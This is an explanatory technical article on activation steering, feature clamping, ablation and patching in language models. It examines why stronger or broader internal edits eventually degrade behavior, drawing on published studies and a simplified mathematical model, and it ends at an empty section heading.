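# Why intervening on more model components eventually makes behavior worse

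## Internal edits and how their size is measured

Before a language model outputs the next word, it turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers can change these activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. Some want to change the model's behavior, for example to make it refuse more dangerous requests or flatter users less. Others want to know which parts of the network produce a behavior, so they disable or swap parts and observe how the output changes. In both cases, a modest edit often does roughly what the researchers intended, but a larger one makes the model's behavior worse.

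*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a small example. Qwen3-1.7B, an open chat model, falls back on a narrow philosophical vocabulary when someone asks it an open question, such as what fascinates it. The researchers found internal directions associated with this habit. Suppressing the strongest one reduced the typical vocabulary to between 9 and 40 percent of its normal rate across the three models they studied. When they pushed Qwen's activations away from any one of three such directions, with a coefficient of −500, the model could still write a tomato soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they pushed away from all three at once with the same coefficient, the recipes and tyre instructions kept their sentence structure, but placeholder tokens replaced the content words, and the explanation of a car engine repeated itself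 in a loop. The damage was uneven (a strict detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 completions), but no single suppression at that coefficient had caused similar damage.

### What there is to edit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector h for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its own output back to it. A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, processes each position on its own. Slightly simplified from the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, one layer performs two steps:

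h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Components only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer or a researcher adds stays there to the end unless something later cancels it. "Norm" stands for normalization, which rescales the vector to a roughly standard length before any component reads it. If someone adds a very long vector to the stream, normalization therefore shrinks everything else in it.

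*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on two hypotheses that would explain why adding a vector to a network's activations changes its behavior in a meaningful way. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, moving an activation along one concept's direction also moves it a little along others. Both remain hypotheses, though the editing methods below depend on something like them being true.

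Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder converts an activation h into a long list of feature activations z₁, z₂, ..., nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original approximately, as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁, d₂, ...:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

where b is a constant vector. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

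### Four ways to edit

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a number α, to the residual stream at some layer:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α steers away from the concept. Most researchers compute v as a difference of means. For example, *Persona Non Grata* (2026), on steering models toward personality traits, uses 200 pairs of sentences for each trait. Each pair has one sentence high in the trait and one low in it, matched for length, topic and syntax. The researchers run both sentences through the model and record the residual stream at the last token of each. They subtract the low-trait activation from the high-trait one, average the 200 differences and scale the result to length 1. Whatever the two sentences share should largely cancel in the subtraction, leaving the trait.

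Some researchers have the model write the contrasting texts itself and average its activations over all tokens of each response. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does this with pairs of opposed persona instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026) also keeps only responses that a judge model scores at least 50 out of 100 on both showing the trait and coherence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues generate 500 texts for each side, and they try both negative texts that express the opposite concept and negative texts that the model produces from an empty prompt. The resulting vectors differ. With opposites, the vector for joy runs from something like gloom to joy, and with empty-prompt text it runs from ordinary prose to joy.

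Clamping is the second edit. Instead of adding a set amount of a feature, the researcher fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c, high to amplify it or low to dampen it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, clamps features that mediate refusal to high values, so that the model turns down more unsafe prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the procedure. They encode the activation and compute the error e, meaning the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. They overwrite the one feature's value with c and leave all the others alone. Then they decode and add e back. Because the decoder is linear, most of the terms cancel, and the whole procedure reduces to

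h ← h + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's activation before the edit and d its direction. So clamping amounts to steering along d with a coefficient that depends on the input. If the feature was silent, it gets the full push of c, and if it already stood at c, nothing happens. Adding the error back is not a technicality. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves room for a good deal that they missed, and without e the edit would delete all of that as well.

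Ablation removes a component's contribution. Suppose an attention head or MLP block writes the vector m into the stream on the current input. Ablation swaps in a substitute m*:

h ← h − m + m*

In zero ablation, m* is zero. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over a dataset, and in resample ablation, its output on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning to the network. If a head writes roughly the same constant on every input, later layers may depend on it, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the information the head carries. Researchers can also ablate a direction v of length 1 by subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it: h ← h − (h·v)v.

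The fourth edit, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". Call the first the clean prompt x and the second the corrupted prompt x′, and write m(x) for what a component outputs on x. The copying can go either way:

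denoising: run the model on x′ and replace m(x′) with m(x)

noising: run the model on x and replace m(x) with m(x′)

Denoising tests whether the clean activations are sufficient to restore the clean answer, and noising tests whether they are necessary to keep it. The two tests are not symmetric, because the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt in denoising and the clean prompt in noising. Noising, also called resample ablation, is the current default for measuring how much a component matters, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). Both methods work on a single head or a whole set of components. According to *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), the unit can be anything from an entire layer to one neuron, or a subspace that spans multiple neurons.

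A patching result depends heavily on the second prompt. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the components that process the landmark, while translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian reveals those that track the language. Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of changing its words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tests a version in which the noise added to the crucial tokens is three times as large as the normal spread of token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with.

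### Strength and breadth

An edit can grow in strength or breadth. Strength is how far the edit moves the activations, measured in steering by α. Breadth is how many components, layers or token positions the researcher edits at once, and k is the number of components. "Dose" refers to either strength or breadth when it does not matter which one an experiment varies.

The size of an edit depends on the coefficient α, the length of v, and the length of the activations v is added to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* raises α from 0 to 2.5, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go as far as 1000 in either direction, but these figures alone don't show which edit is larger. In the three models of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the residual stream had an average length of about 1577 (Qwen), 772 (Gemma) and 35 (Llama) at the edited layers. If v has length 1, a coefficient of 10 adds a vector about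 29% as long as the average activation in Llama, but only about 0.6% as long in Qwen. The average can also vary within a model. Qwen's figure is for the prompt, and on the tokens it generates the average is nearer 840, so a coefficient of 1000 adds a vector longer than the typical activation there.

Measuring the change itself is more informative. All four edits have the form h ← h + δ, where δ is αv for steering, (c − z)d for clamping, and the replacement minus the original for ablation and patching. A common measure is the length of δ relative to the length of h. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report the ratio of the stream vector's length after the edit to its length before, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Both are useful because an edit can turn a vector a long way without lengthening it. Ablation and patching have no coefficient to adjust, so their strength depends on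 the component's original output and what replaces it. Researchers can still vary the strength gradually, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues do by moving a head's activation in steps from its clean value to its corrupted one. There is no agreed upper limit on edit strength, and Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiply feature values by as much as fifteen.

Strength and breadth are easy to confuse because each extra edit also moves the activations further. Suppose we add k directions of length 1 at the same layer, each scaled by the same α. The total displacement is |α| times the length of their sum, which is |α|√k if the directions are at right angles to each other and |α|k if they all point the same way.

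In the Qwen example, the three directions had pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the squared length of their sum is 3 + 2 × (−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11) = 3.66, and the length is 1.91. A joint edit at −500 therefore moved the activations by about 955. Going from one feature to three at a fixed coefficient tripled the breadth and nearly doubled the distance, so that comparison alone can't show which change emptied the recipes. To change only the breadth, an experimenter would have to reduce the joint coefficient to about −262 or compare the joint edit with a single-feature edit of about the same total length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did the latter by also running the single feature at −1000.

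Editing more layers, token positions or heads changes the total edit in different ways. A vector added at one layer is still in the stream at the next, so adding it at each of k layers can build up a displacement of kα by the last one, not counting how the layers in between respond. Editing more token positions does not increase the displacement at any one of them, but later attention heads then draw on many edited positions instead of one or two. Ablating each additional head removes another vector from the sum. When researchers report only k, they have usually varied the total displacement too, and few designs hold it fixed.

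### Measuring the outcome

Every edit has a target effect, which is the change the researchers want, and side effects, which are all the other changes. Different measures capture different parts of these effects.

For tasks with one right answer, circuit researchers mostly use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. With the Colosseum prompt, that is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, largely because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. Probabilities are not, so the same two-point rise in a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can still mislead in denoising, where the model starts out favoring the wrong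 answer. A patch that simply damages the model will lower that answer's logit, which looks like a partial recovery.

When the target is a trait or a topic, there is no single correct token, so researchers usually ask a second language model to judge the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sample 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and report the share in which the judge finds the concept. A text can score perfectly on that measure and still be unreadable. AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, therefore has a judge give each text 0, 1 or 2 for three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain, the overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them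 makes the whole rating zero. A fall in the overall rating could come from a missing concept or from poor fluency, so the separate scores are needed to identify the cause.

Benchmark accuracy shows whether a model has kept abilities that the edit was not meant to change. A common benchmark is MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse, because an edit can lower the model's confidence in its answers without changing them.

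A finer measure is how much the edit raises cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next in a sample of text. A rise of 0.69 means that the probability of the correct token has roughly halved, in the geometric average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compute cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. A rise can mean that the edit damaged the model or that it worked as intended. A model steered toward joy assigns more probability to joyful words in places where ordinary web pages have none, so its cross-entropy rises even if its own writing is fluent.

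## What it means for behavior to get worse as the dose rises

The finding that a larger dose makes behavior worse can mean at least five different things. The target effect may shrink or reverse. It may hold steady or keep growing while side effects also grow. A score that combines the target effect and side effects may peak even though neither of them does. The target effect may level off, so that a larger dose adds only side effects. Or inputs may respond so differently that the average effect falls while many inputs still move in the intended direction. These differences matter when choosing a dose. A stronger edit has no benefit once the target effect has truly reversed, but it may still be worthwhile past the peak of a combined score if the user cares much more about the target than about fluency.

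### The target effect reverses

A curve that rises and then falls has a positive slope at one dose and a negative slope at another. *On non-monotonic steady state response curves* (2026), a mathematical paper on how a system's steady state responds to an input, calls this a biphasic response. The definition covers both an effect that only shrinks from its peak and one that drops below the level of the unedited model, where the edit does the opposite of what was intended.

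Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a peak of this kind in the target effect itself. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including pirate talk, neuroticism, sycophancy and overuse of capital letters, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 on trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait expression rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A minority of behaviors, mostly those involving style and formatting, gained from stronger steering.

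The decline in trait expression is real, but its cause is unclear. A judge can't find much pirate in text that has become repetitive, so the trait score may drop because the output no longer contains an answer that could express the trait. Pinto (2026) reports an extreme case in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B inside a tool-using agent, the measured response was 0.995 at a dose of 30 but −0.005 at a dose of 43, by which point the output was incoherent. A standard S-shaped curve fitted through these points came out upside down. The fit put the dose for half the effect about 20 units higher in the agent than in the same model in chat, while reading the halfway point directly from the data put it about 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded the case from the main results. Scoring the trait at each dose only in outputs that are still coherent is one way to distinguish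 a reversal in the trait from a collapse in coherence.

Some directions have the opposite of the intended effect at every dose. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably indicate a concept's presence, yet adding them suppresses the concept and subtracting them promotes it. A larger dose makes the result worse here too, but the edit was counterproductive even at small doses because its sign was wrong, and flipping the sign fixes it.

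### The target effect holds while side effects grow

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questionnaires as 100 different personas. In psychology experiments, people often write about a time they felt grateful or lacked control, to bring on that feeling. Fan instead added a direction for the feeling to the model's activations, at four strengths from 1.8 to 3.9. The induced feeling grew with each increase in strength, but so did the number of unusable outputs. At the top strength, Fan could extract numerical answers from only 72% of the gratitude runs and 77% of the lack-of-control runs. The averages at that strength therefore cover only the runs with usable answers, and it is unknown how the missing answers would have changed them.

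Fan's experiment also shows that a steady rise can itself be a failure, because the aim was to match the effect of the writing task. For gratitude, the edit matched that effect at a strength of about 2.7 and overshot it at higher strengths. For lack of control, the edit overshot even at the lowest strength.

Scoring the target behavior and the quality of the text separately shows the trade-off between them. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model toward seven types of question. The score for matching the type rises with the steering coefficient, but the score for fluency and format drops when the coefficient is large. The paper's plots connect points with a line only where the fluency and format score is above 4.0, so readers can see which gains came with damaged text.

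Side effects appear even while the text is still intact, though. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first found the widest range of coefficients that left the text intact for each behavior they steered. They then sampled five strengths within that range and had a judge score every output on 67 behaviors. Across three models, between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviors were coupled, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median coupling moved the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Much of this was a shift between elaborate and terse answers. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness also made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

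Ong and colleagues found these relationships nearly linear, so a smaller dose should shrink the side effects without removing them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for plain steering of Llama-3.2-3B, where the target effect and the spillover onto other values grew roughly in proportion as the strength rose from 15 to 45. Such results don't identify a best dose, because that depends on how much the side effects matter to the user.

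### A combined score peaks although neither part does

Researchers often avoid that judgment by combining the two measures into one number and maximizing it. As an invented example, suppose that editing k components achieves the target with probability 1 − 0.7^k, as it would if each component independently had a 30% chance of producing the behavior. Suppose also that coherence is exp(−(k/8)²), which falls slowly at first and then faster.

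| k (invented example) | Target success | Coherence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The product of target success and coherence peaks at k = 4, although target success never falls and coherence never recovers as k rises. The product grows roughly as long as adding a component raises target success by a larger percentage than it lowers coherence. From three components to four, success rises by 16% and coherence drops by 10%. From four to five, success rises by 9% and coherence drops by 13%. The location of the peak also depends on the formula. Someone who cares more about the target might square target success before multiplying, and the best k for the same model would then be 5.

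The harmonic mean of AxBench's three ratings builds in a peak even more firmly:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Text from the unedited model usually lacks the concept, so its concept rating is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Text from a model steered far too hard also scores zero, because it doesn't follow the instruction. If the edit works at all, the score must therefore rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. The score can fall even when the concept rating doesn't. For example, if stronger steering raises the concept rating from 1 to 2 but lowers the other two ratings from 2 to 1, the score drops from 1.5 to 1.2.

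Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also examined the component scores in *AxBench*. With every steering method they tried on two Gemma models, a larger steering factor steadily lowered the instruction score. The concept score rose and then fell when they steered at earlier layers, but more or less kept rising at later layers. So the same peak in the overall score can come from a reversal in the concept score at one layer and a pure trade-off between the two scores at another. Their main results don't show which occurred, because they choose the best of 14 factors for each concept and report only the score at that factor.

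*Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which uses the same kind of score on ten concepts, shows how far the individual scores can diverge from the overall score. With the best factor for each concept, its method reached an average concept score of 0.78 but an overall score of only 0.20. At a factor of 50, instruction-following still averaged 1.84 out of 2. From 200 upward, instruction-following and fluency both collapsed, so further gains in the concept score no longer raised the overall score.

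As Jørgensen and Hansen explain, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each text's scores before averaging over texts. If half the texts contain the concept but ignore the instruction, and the other half follow the instruction without the concept, the average concept and instruction scores are both a respectable 1, but the overall score is zero.

An alternative to merging is to limit the loss of quality and maximize the target effect within that limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend this approach based on their theory of steering strength.

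### Truthful but less informative

In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) measured a real counterpart to the invented example, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. They trained a small classifier for every attention head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and kept the heads whose classifiers did best. As the model writes, these classifiers estimate after each token how far the answer has strayed from the truth. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system deletes the last ten tokens and rewrites them while adding a truthfulness direction at the selected heads, more strongly when the estimated deviation is larger. When the system steered without deleting tokens, the combined score was 62.1, below the unedited model's 66.5.

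That combined score is the percentage of truthful answers times the percentage of informative ones, with two separately trained models judging the answers. The unedited model was truthful 66.8% of the time and informative 99.5% of the time. In the main experiment, with 24 heads, truthfulness rose to 93.9%, informativeness fell to 85.8%, and the combined score reached 80.6.

Cheng and colleagues then varied both the number of heads and the strength. As either increased, truthfulness kept rising and informativeness kept falling. The product of the two peaked at 18 heads and a strength of 60. Beyond that point the product fell even though truthfulness was still improving, because the model increasingly avoided falsehoods by giving answers with little in them. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test, where an uninformative answer isn't an option, kept rising with truthfulness, so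 its best setting was different.

These doses are not quite comparable with those of ordinary steering. The system does not steer answers it classifies as on track, and Cheng and colleagues point out that this allows a higher strength than steering every answer would.

### The effect levels off, or inputs disagree

When a curve flattens, the behavior may have stopped changing, or the measure may have reached its limit. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers a model that plays the user in a conversation so that it sounds less like an assistant. At layers 11 to 13, the judge's score for informality rose sharply and then flattened near the top of the scale. Text that already scores near the maximum can't score much higher, so the behavior may keep changing without the score reflecting it.

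A larger dose can do more harm than good even if target success only levels off. In the invented example, going from 8 components to 12 raises target success only from 0.94 to 0.99, while coherence drops from 0.37 to 0.11.

Averages can also mislead because the same edit often pushes different inputs in opposite directions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured the response of each input separately on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) later found that the average effect across 36 such datasets was positive even though about a third of all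 inputs moved the wrong way (from 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset).

Such a mixture can make an edit go from helpful to harmful on average, even if it does so for no single prompt. Suppose, in another invented case, that 60% of prompts gain one point by dose 1 and then stay there, while the other 40% lose one point for every unit of dose. The average change is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 at dose 1 and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 at dose 2.

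Braun and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both establish that inputs disagree, but neither study shows that the disagreement pulls the average down as the dose rises, so whether it explains any published decline remains open. Braun and colleagues ran most of their experiments at a single strength. Tan and colleagues used seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, but summarized each curve by the slope of a straight line, which can't capture a peak.

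Averaging over features or prompts also blurs the shape of the curve. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calibrates the strength for each feature separately, because the same strength turns the text into gibberish for some features and barely affects it for others. If the text collapses abruptly for every feature but at different strengths, average quality will decline gradually. Prompts also vary in how they respond to a given strength. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of them resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 moved the logits of nearly all of them, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic.

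### Three curves from one model

The dose-response curve can take different shapes within a single model. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The model acted as an agent in 50 scenarios, where it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user, and it called no tool in 38% of scenarios.

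Yap built steering vectors for five traits and counted "proactive" calls, meaning any tool call other than a question to the user. The table covers three of the traits, with the vector added at every token position.

| Multiplier | Autonomy: proactive calls | Autonomy: no tool call | Tool-use eagerness: proactive calls | Tool-use eagerness: no tool call | Deference: proactive calls | Deference: no tool call |
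|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% | 0.44 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% | 1.22 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | not given | not given | not given | not given |

Autonomy and deference show a rise and then a cliff. The autonomy vector raised proactive calls about sevenfold at a multiplier of 2, held most of that at 3 and stopped all tool use at 5. With deference, the cliff came at 3. (The deference vector's name is misleading, since adding it made the model ask the user less.)

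Tool-use eagerness dipped at a multiplier of 2, where 58% of scenarios had no tool call, which is worse than with no steering. At 3, that share fell to 26% and the model settled into a new behavior, making more than four calls per scenario, 88% of them web searches. Yap calls this a phase transition. However, the evidence for the dip is thin. It amounts to ten scenarios out of 50 and appears only in the share of scenarios without a call, while the average number of proactive calls rose at every step.

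Yap found that stronger steering for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behavior. The model asked the user fewer questions and did nothing in their place. Even in the best setting for risk calibration, the model made no tool call in 70% of scenarios.

These failures could have looked like successes under a different measure. Questions to the user averaged 0.12 per scenario at an autonomy multiplier of 2 and zero at 5, so by that count the model was most autonomous when it had stopped acting altogether. Yap's autonomy score has the same weakness, because any run without a question to the user gets full marks. At a multiplier of 2, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors each raised the score by 1.29 standard deviations, more than the 0.94 from the autonomy vector. Yap takes this as a sign that all five vectors act on a single disposition to act rather than ask. For these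 two vectors, it seems more likely that the model asked fewer questions without acting much more, since they raised proactive calls by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### What a study has to report

A reader can identify the pattern only if the study gives the target effect and the side effects separately, at every dose, next to the unedited model. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, offer a good template for the separation. Their measure of effectiveness divides the gain on the target by the room that was left for improvement:

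effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

averaged over the target's datasets. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore counts as 0.5. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the square root of the mean squared change on all the other datasets. Squaring keeps an improvement in one place from cancelling a deterioration in another. But they choose one layer and coefficient for each method by a search, and a reader who wants to know about dose needs both numbers along the whole curve.

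Pinto requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and include the point where the effect is half complete. Of 25 pairs of dose curves from Pinto's own earlier work, one met that standard. With fewer doses, researchers can't separate potency (how small a dose is enough) from efficacy (how large the effect can get). In all five cases where Pinto could make the comparison, steering looked stronger in an agent than in chat at one dose and weaker at another. A narrow range can also make an edit look as if it has no effect. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46 of 100 features at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model never reached the threshold for success within the tested range. The paper marks them as censored instead of unsteerable because the raw outputs did change under strong steering.

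Researchers should report how many outputs are unusable at each dose and whether they dropped those outputs or scored them as failures. Dropping them can make a collapse look like a plateau, while scoring them as zero can make it look like a reversal. For the remaining inputs, the share that moved in the wrong direction is more informative than an error bar around the mean.

Pinto tests random directions of the same length at every dose to show how much of a decline any push of that size would cause. These controls are even more important in studies that measure dose by the number of heads or features, because each added component usually increases the size of the total push.

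## Turning up one direction: why steering strength has an optimum

The simplest case is varying the strength α of one steering vector at one layer. Behavior still gets worse when α is high, even though there is no second edit to interfere with the first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out why in a model simple enough to solve exactly, then looked for the same patterns in real language models.

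### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model divides the vocabulary into non-overlapping sets of tokens of equal size, called concepts, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. The context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from another. The probability of each possible next token depends only on whether it belongs to the context's concept. It is a if the token does and a lower value, b, if it doesn't. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

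The network stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, normalization or later layers. Training can set each h to any value, and the theory assumes that the trained, unsteered model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its data. The steering vector v is the usual difference between the mean h of contexts that belong to the target concept and the mean h of contexts that don't.

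Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to neat sets of tokens. In return, they get an exact formula. Because W is linear, steering adds α times a fixed number M(z) to the logit of each token z, apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. The steered probabilities are then

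p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Under the assumptions above, M equals log(a/b) for every token in the target concept, which is positive, and it is zero or negative for every other token.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

The slope of each token's probability follows from the formula:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token by its steered probability at that α. A token gains probability as α increases, as long as its M is above this average. Increasing α also moves probability toward tokens with high M, which raises the average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. The probability of the tokens with the lowest M only falls, and the probability of each token in between has exactly one peak. Off-target tokens peak at a smaller α than target tokens because their M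 is lower, so the average exceeds it sooner.

A three-token example shows the pattern. Suppose a prompt leads to the off-target token C with probability 0.90 and to the target tokens A and B with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. Let M be 0 for C, 1 for A and 2 for B. Steering then multiplies their probabilities by 1, e^α and e^(2α), respectively, and rescales them to add up to 1.

| α (invented example) | C | A | B | A + B |
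|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

As α increases, the probabilities of A and B both rise at first, while C's falls. A's probability peaks at about 0.23 when α is near 1.9, where the average M reaches 1. After that, B's probability keeps rising while those of A and C fall, and A's drops to 0.15 at α = 3.

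The probability of a token outside the target concept can also rise at first as steering gets stronger. If the prompt strongly favors tokens with a negative M, a neutral token's M starts out above the average, and its probability peaks before those of the target tokens. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports a similar sequence from amplifying a tennis feature in Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. A coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and a coefficient of 2 to tennis. This example uses one prompt and one random seed, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

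### The concept as a whole keeps rising

Although A falls after its peak, A and B together rise throughout. Write F for the total probability of the target concept. Then

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

This is the equation for logistic growth, except that the growth rate can change with α. The average inside the concept is positive and the average outside is not, so F always increases. It rises slowly near 0, faster in the middle and slowly again near 1, forming an S-shaped curve. In the example, F passes one half at α ≈ 1.6.

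At large positive α, every other concept loses all its probability. For an off-target concept that contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, the theorem's limit formula gives a change equal to minus the starting probability, which leaves zero. (The paper's prose says such a concept returns to its unsteered value, but its formula and proof both give zero.) Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that off-target concepts stayed constant in an earlier theory by Park and colleagues. They suspect the two theories disagree because their assumptions differ, and they accept that the probability of a concept nearly at right angles to v might not change in practice.

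The theory therefore explains how text can get worse while the target concept becomes more probable. At α = 5, the concept has nearly all the probability, but B alone has 97% of it. A model in that state can hardly write a sentence, even about the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that steering works best at a lower strength, where the model favors target tokens but still has several to choose from. They don't derive this strength, and since each token's peak depends on the context, no single α is likely to be best for all prompts.

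### The cost on ordinary text

To measure damage to the model as a whole, the theory uses cross-entropy on the training data. Near α = 0 the increase is

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ × Var(M) × α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already predicts its data perfectly. It sits at the bottom of a bowl, and a step in either direction leads uphill.

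Cross-entropy rises roughly with the square of α, which helps explain why modest steering often works. In the three-token example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in the target concept's probability, from about 0.011 to 0.024, but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy, from 0.0008 to 0.0032. Each further increase of the same size adds more cross-entropy than the last.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. That is true of cross-entropy in their model, but cross-entropy doesn't measure whether the target behavior improves. The result also depends on perfect training. If the unsteered model slightly misfits its data, the slope of cross-entropy at zero steering strength may not be zero, and a small step in one direction could lower cross-entropy.

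### At very large strengths the prompt drops out

In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps climbing as α grows, eventually along a straight line. In a real transformer it levels off, because the model normalizes the residual stream before using it. If h is the activation at the edited layer, the final logits are

norm(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalized input, so R(α) stays bounded however large α gets. The term αv does not, and in the limit the logits become norm(v)Wᵀ, which no longer contains h.

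The prompt's contribution shrinks gradually as α grows. Leaving R aside, if αv is at right angles to h and ten times as long, h accounts for only about a tenth of the length of the normalized vector. As α increases further, the model's next-token probabilities approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt, so cross-entropy reaches a plateau.

### Tests on eleven models

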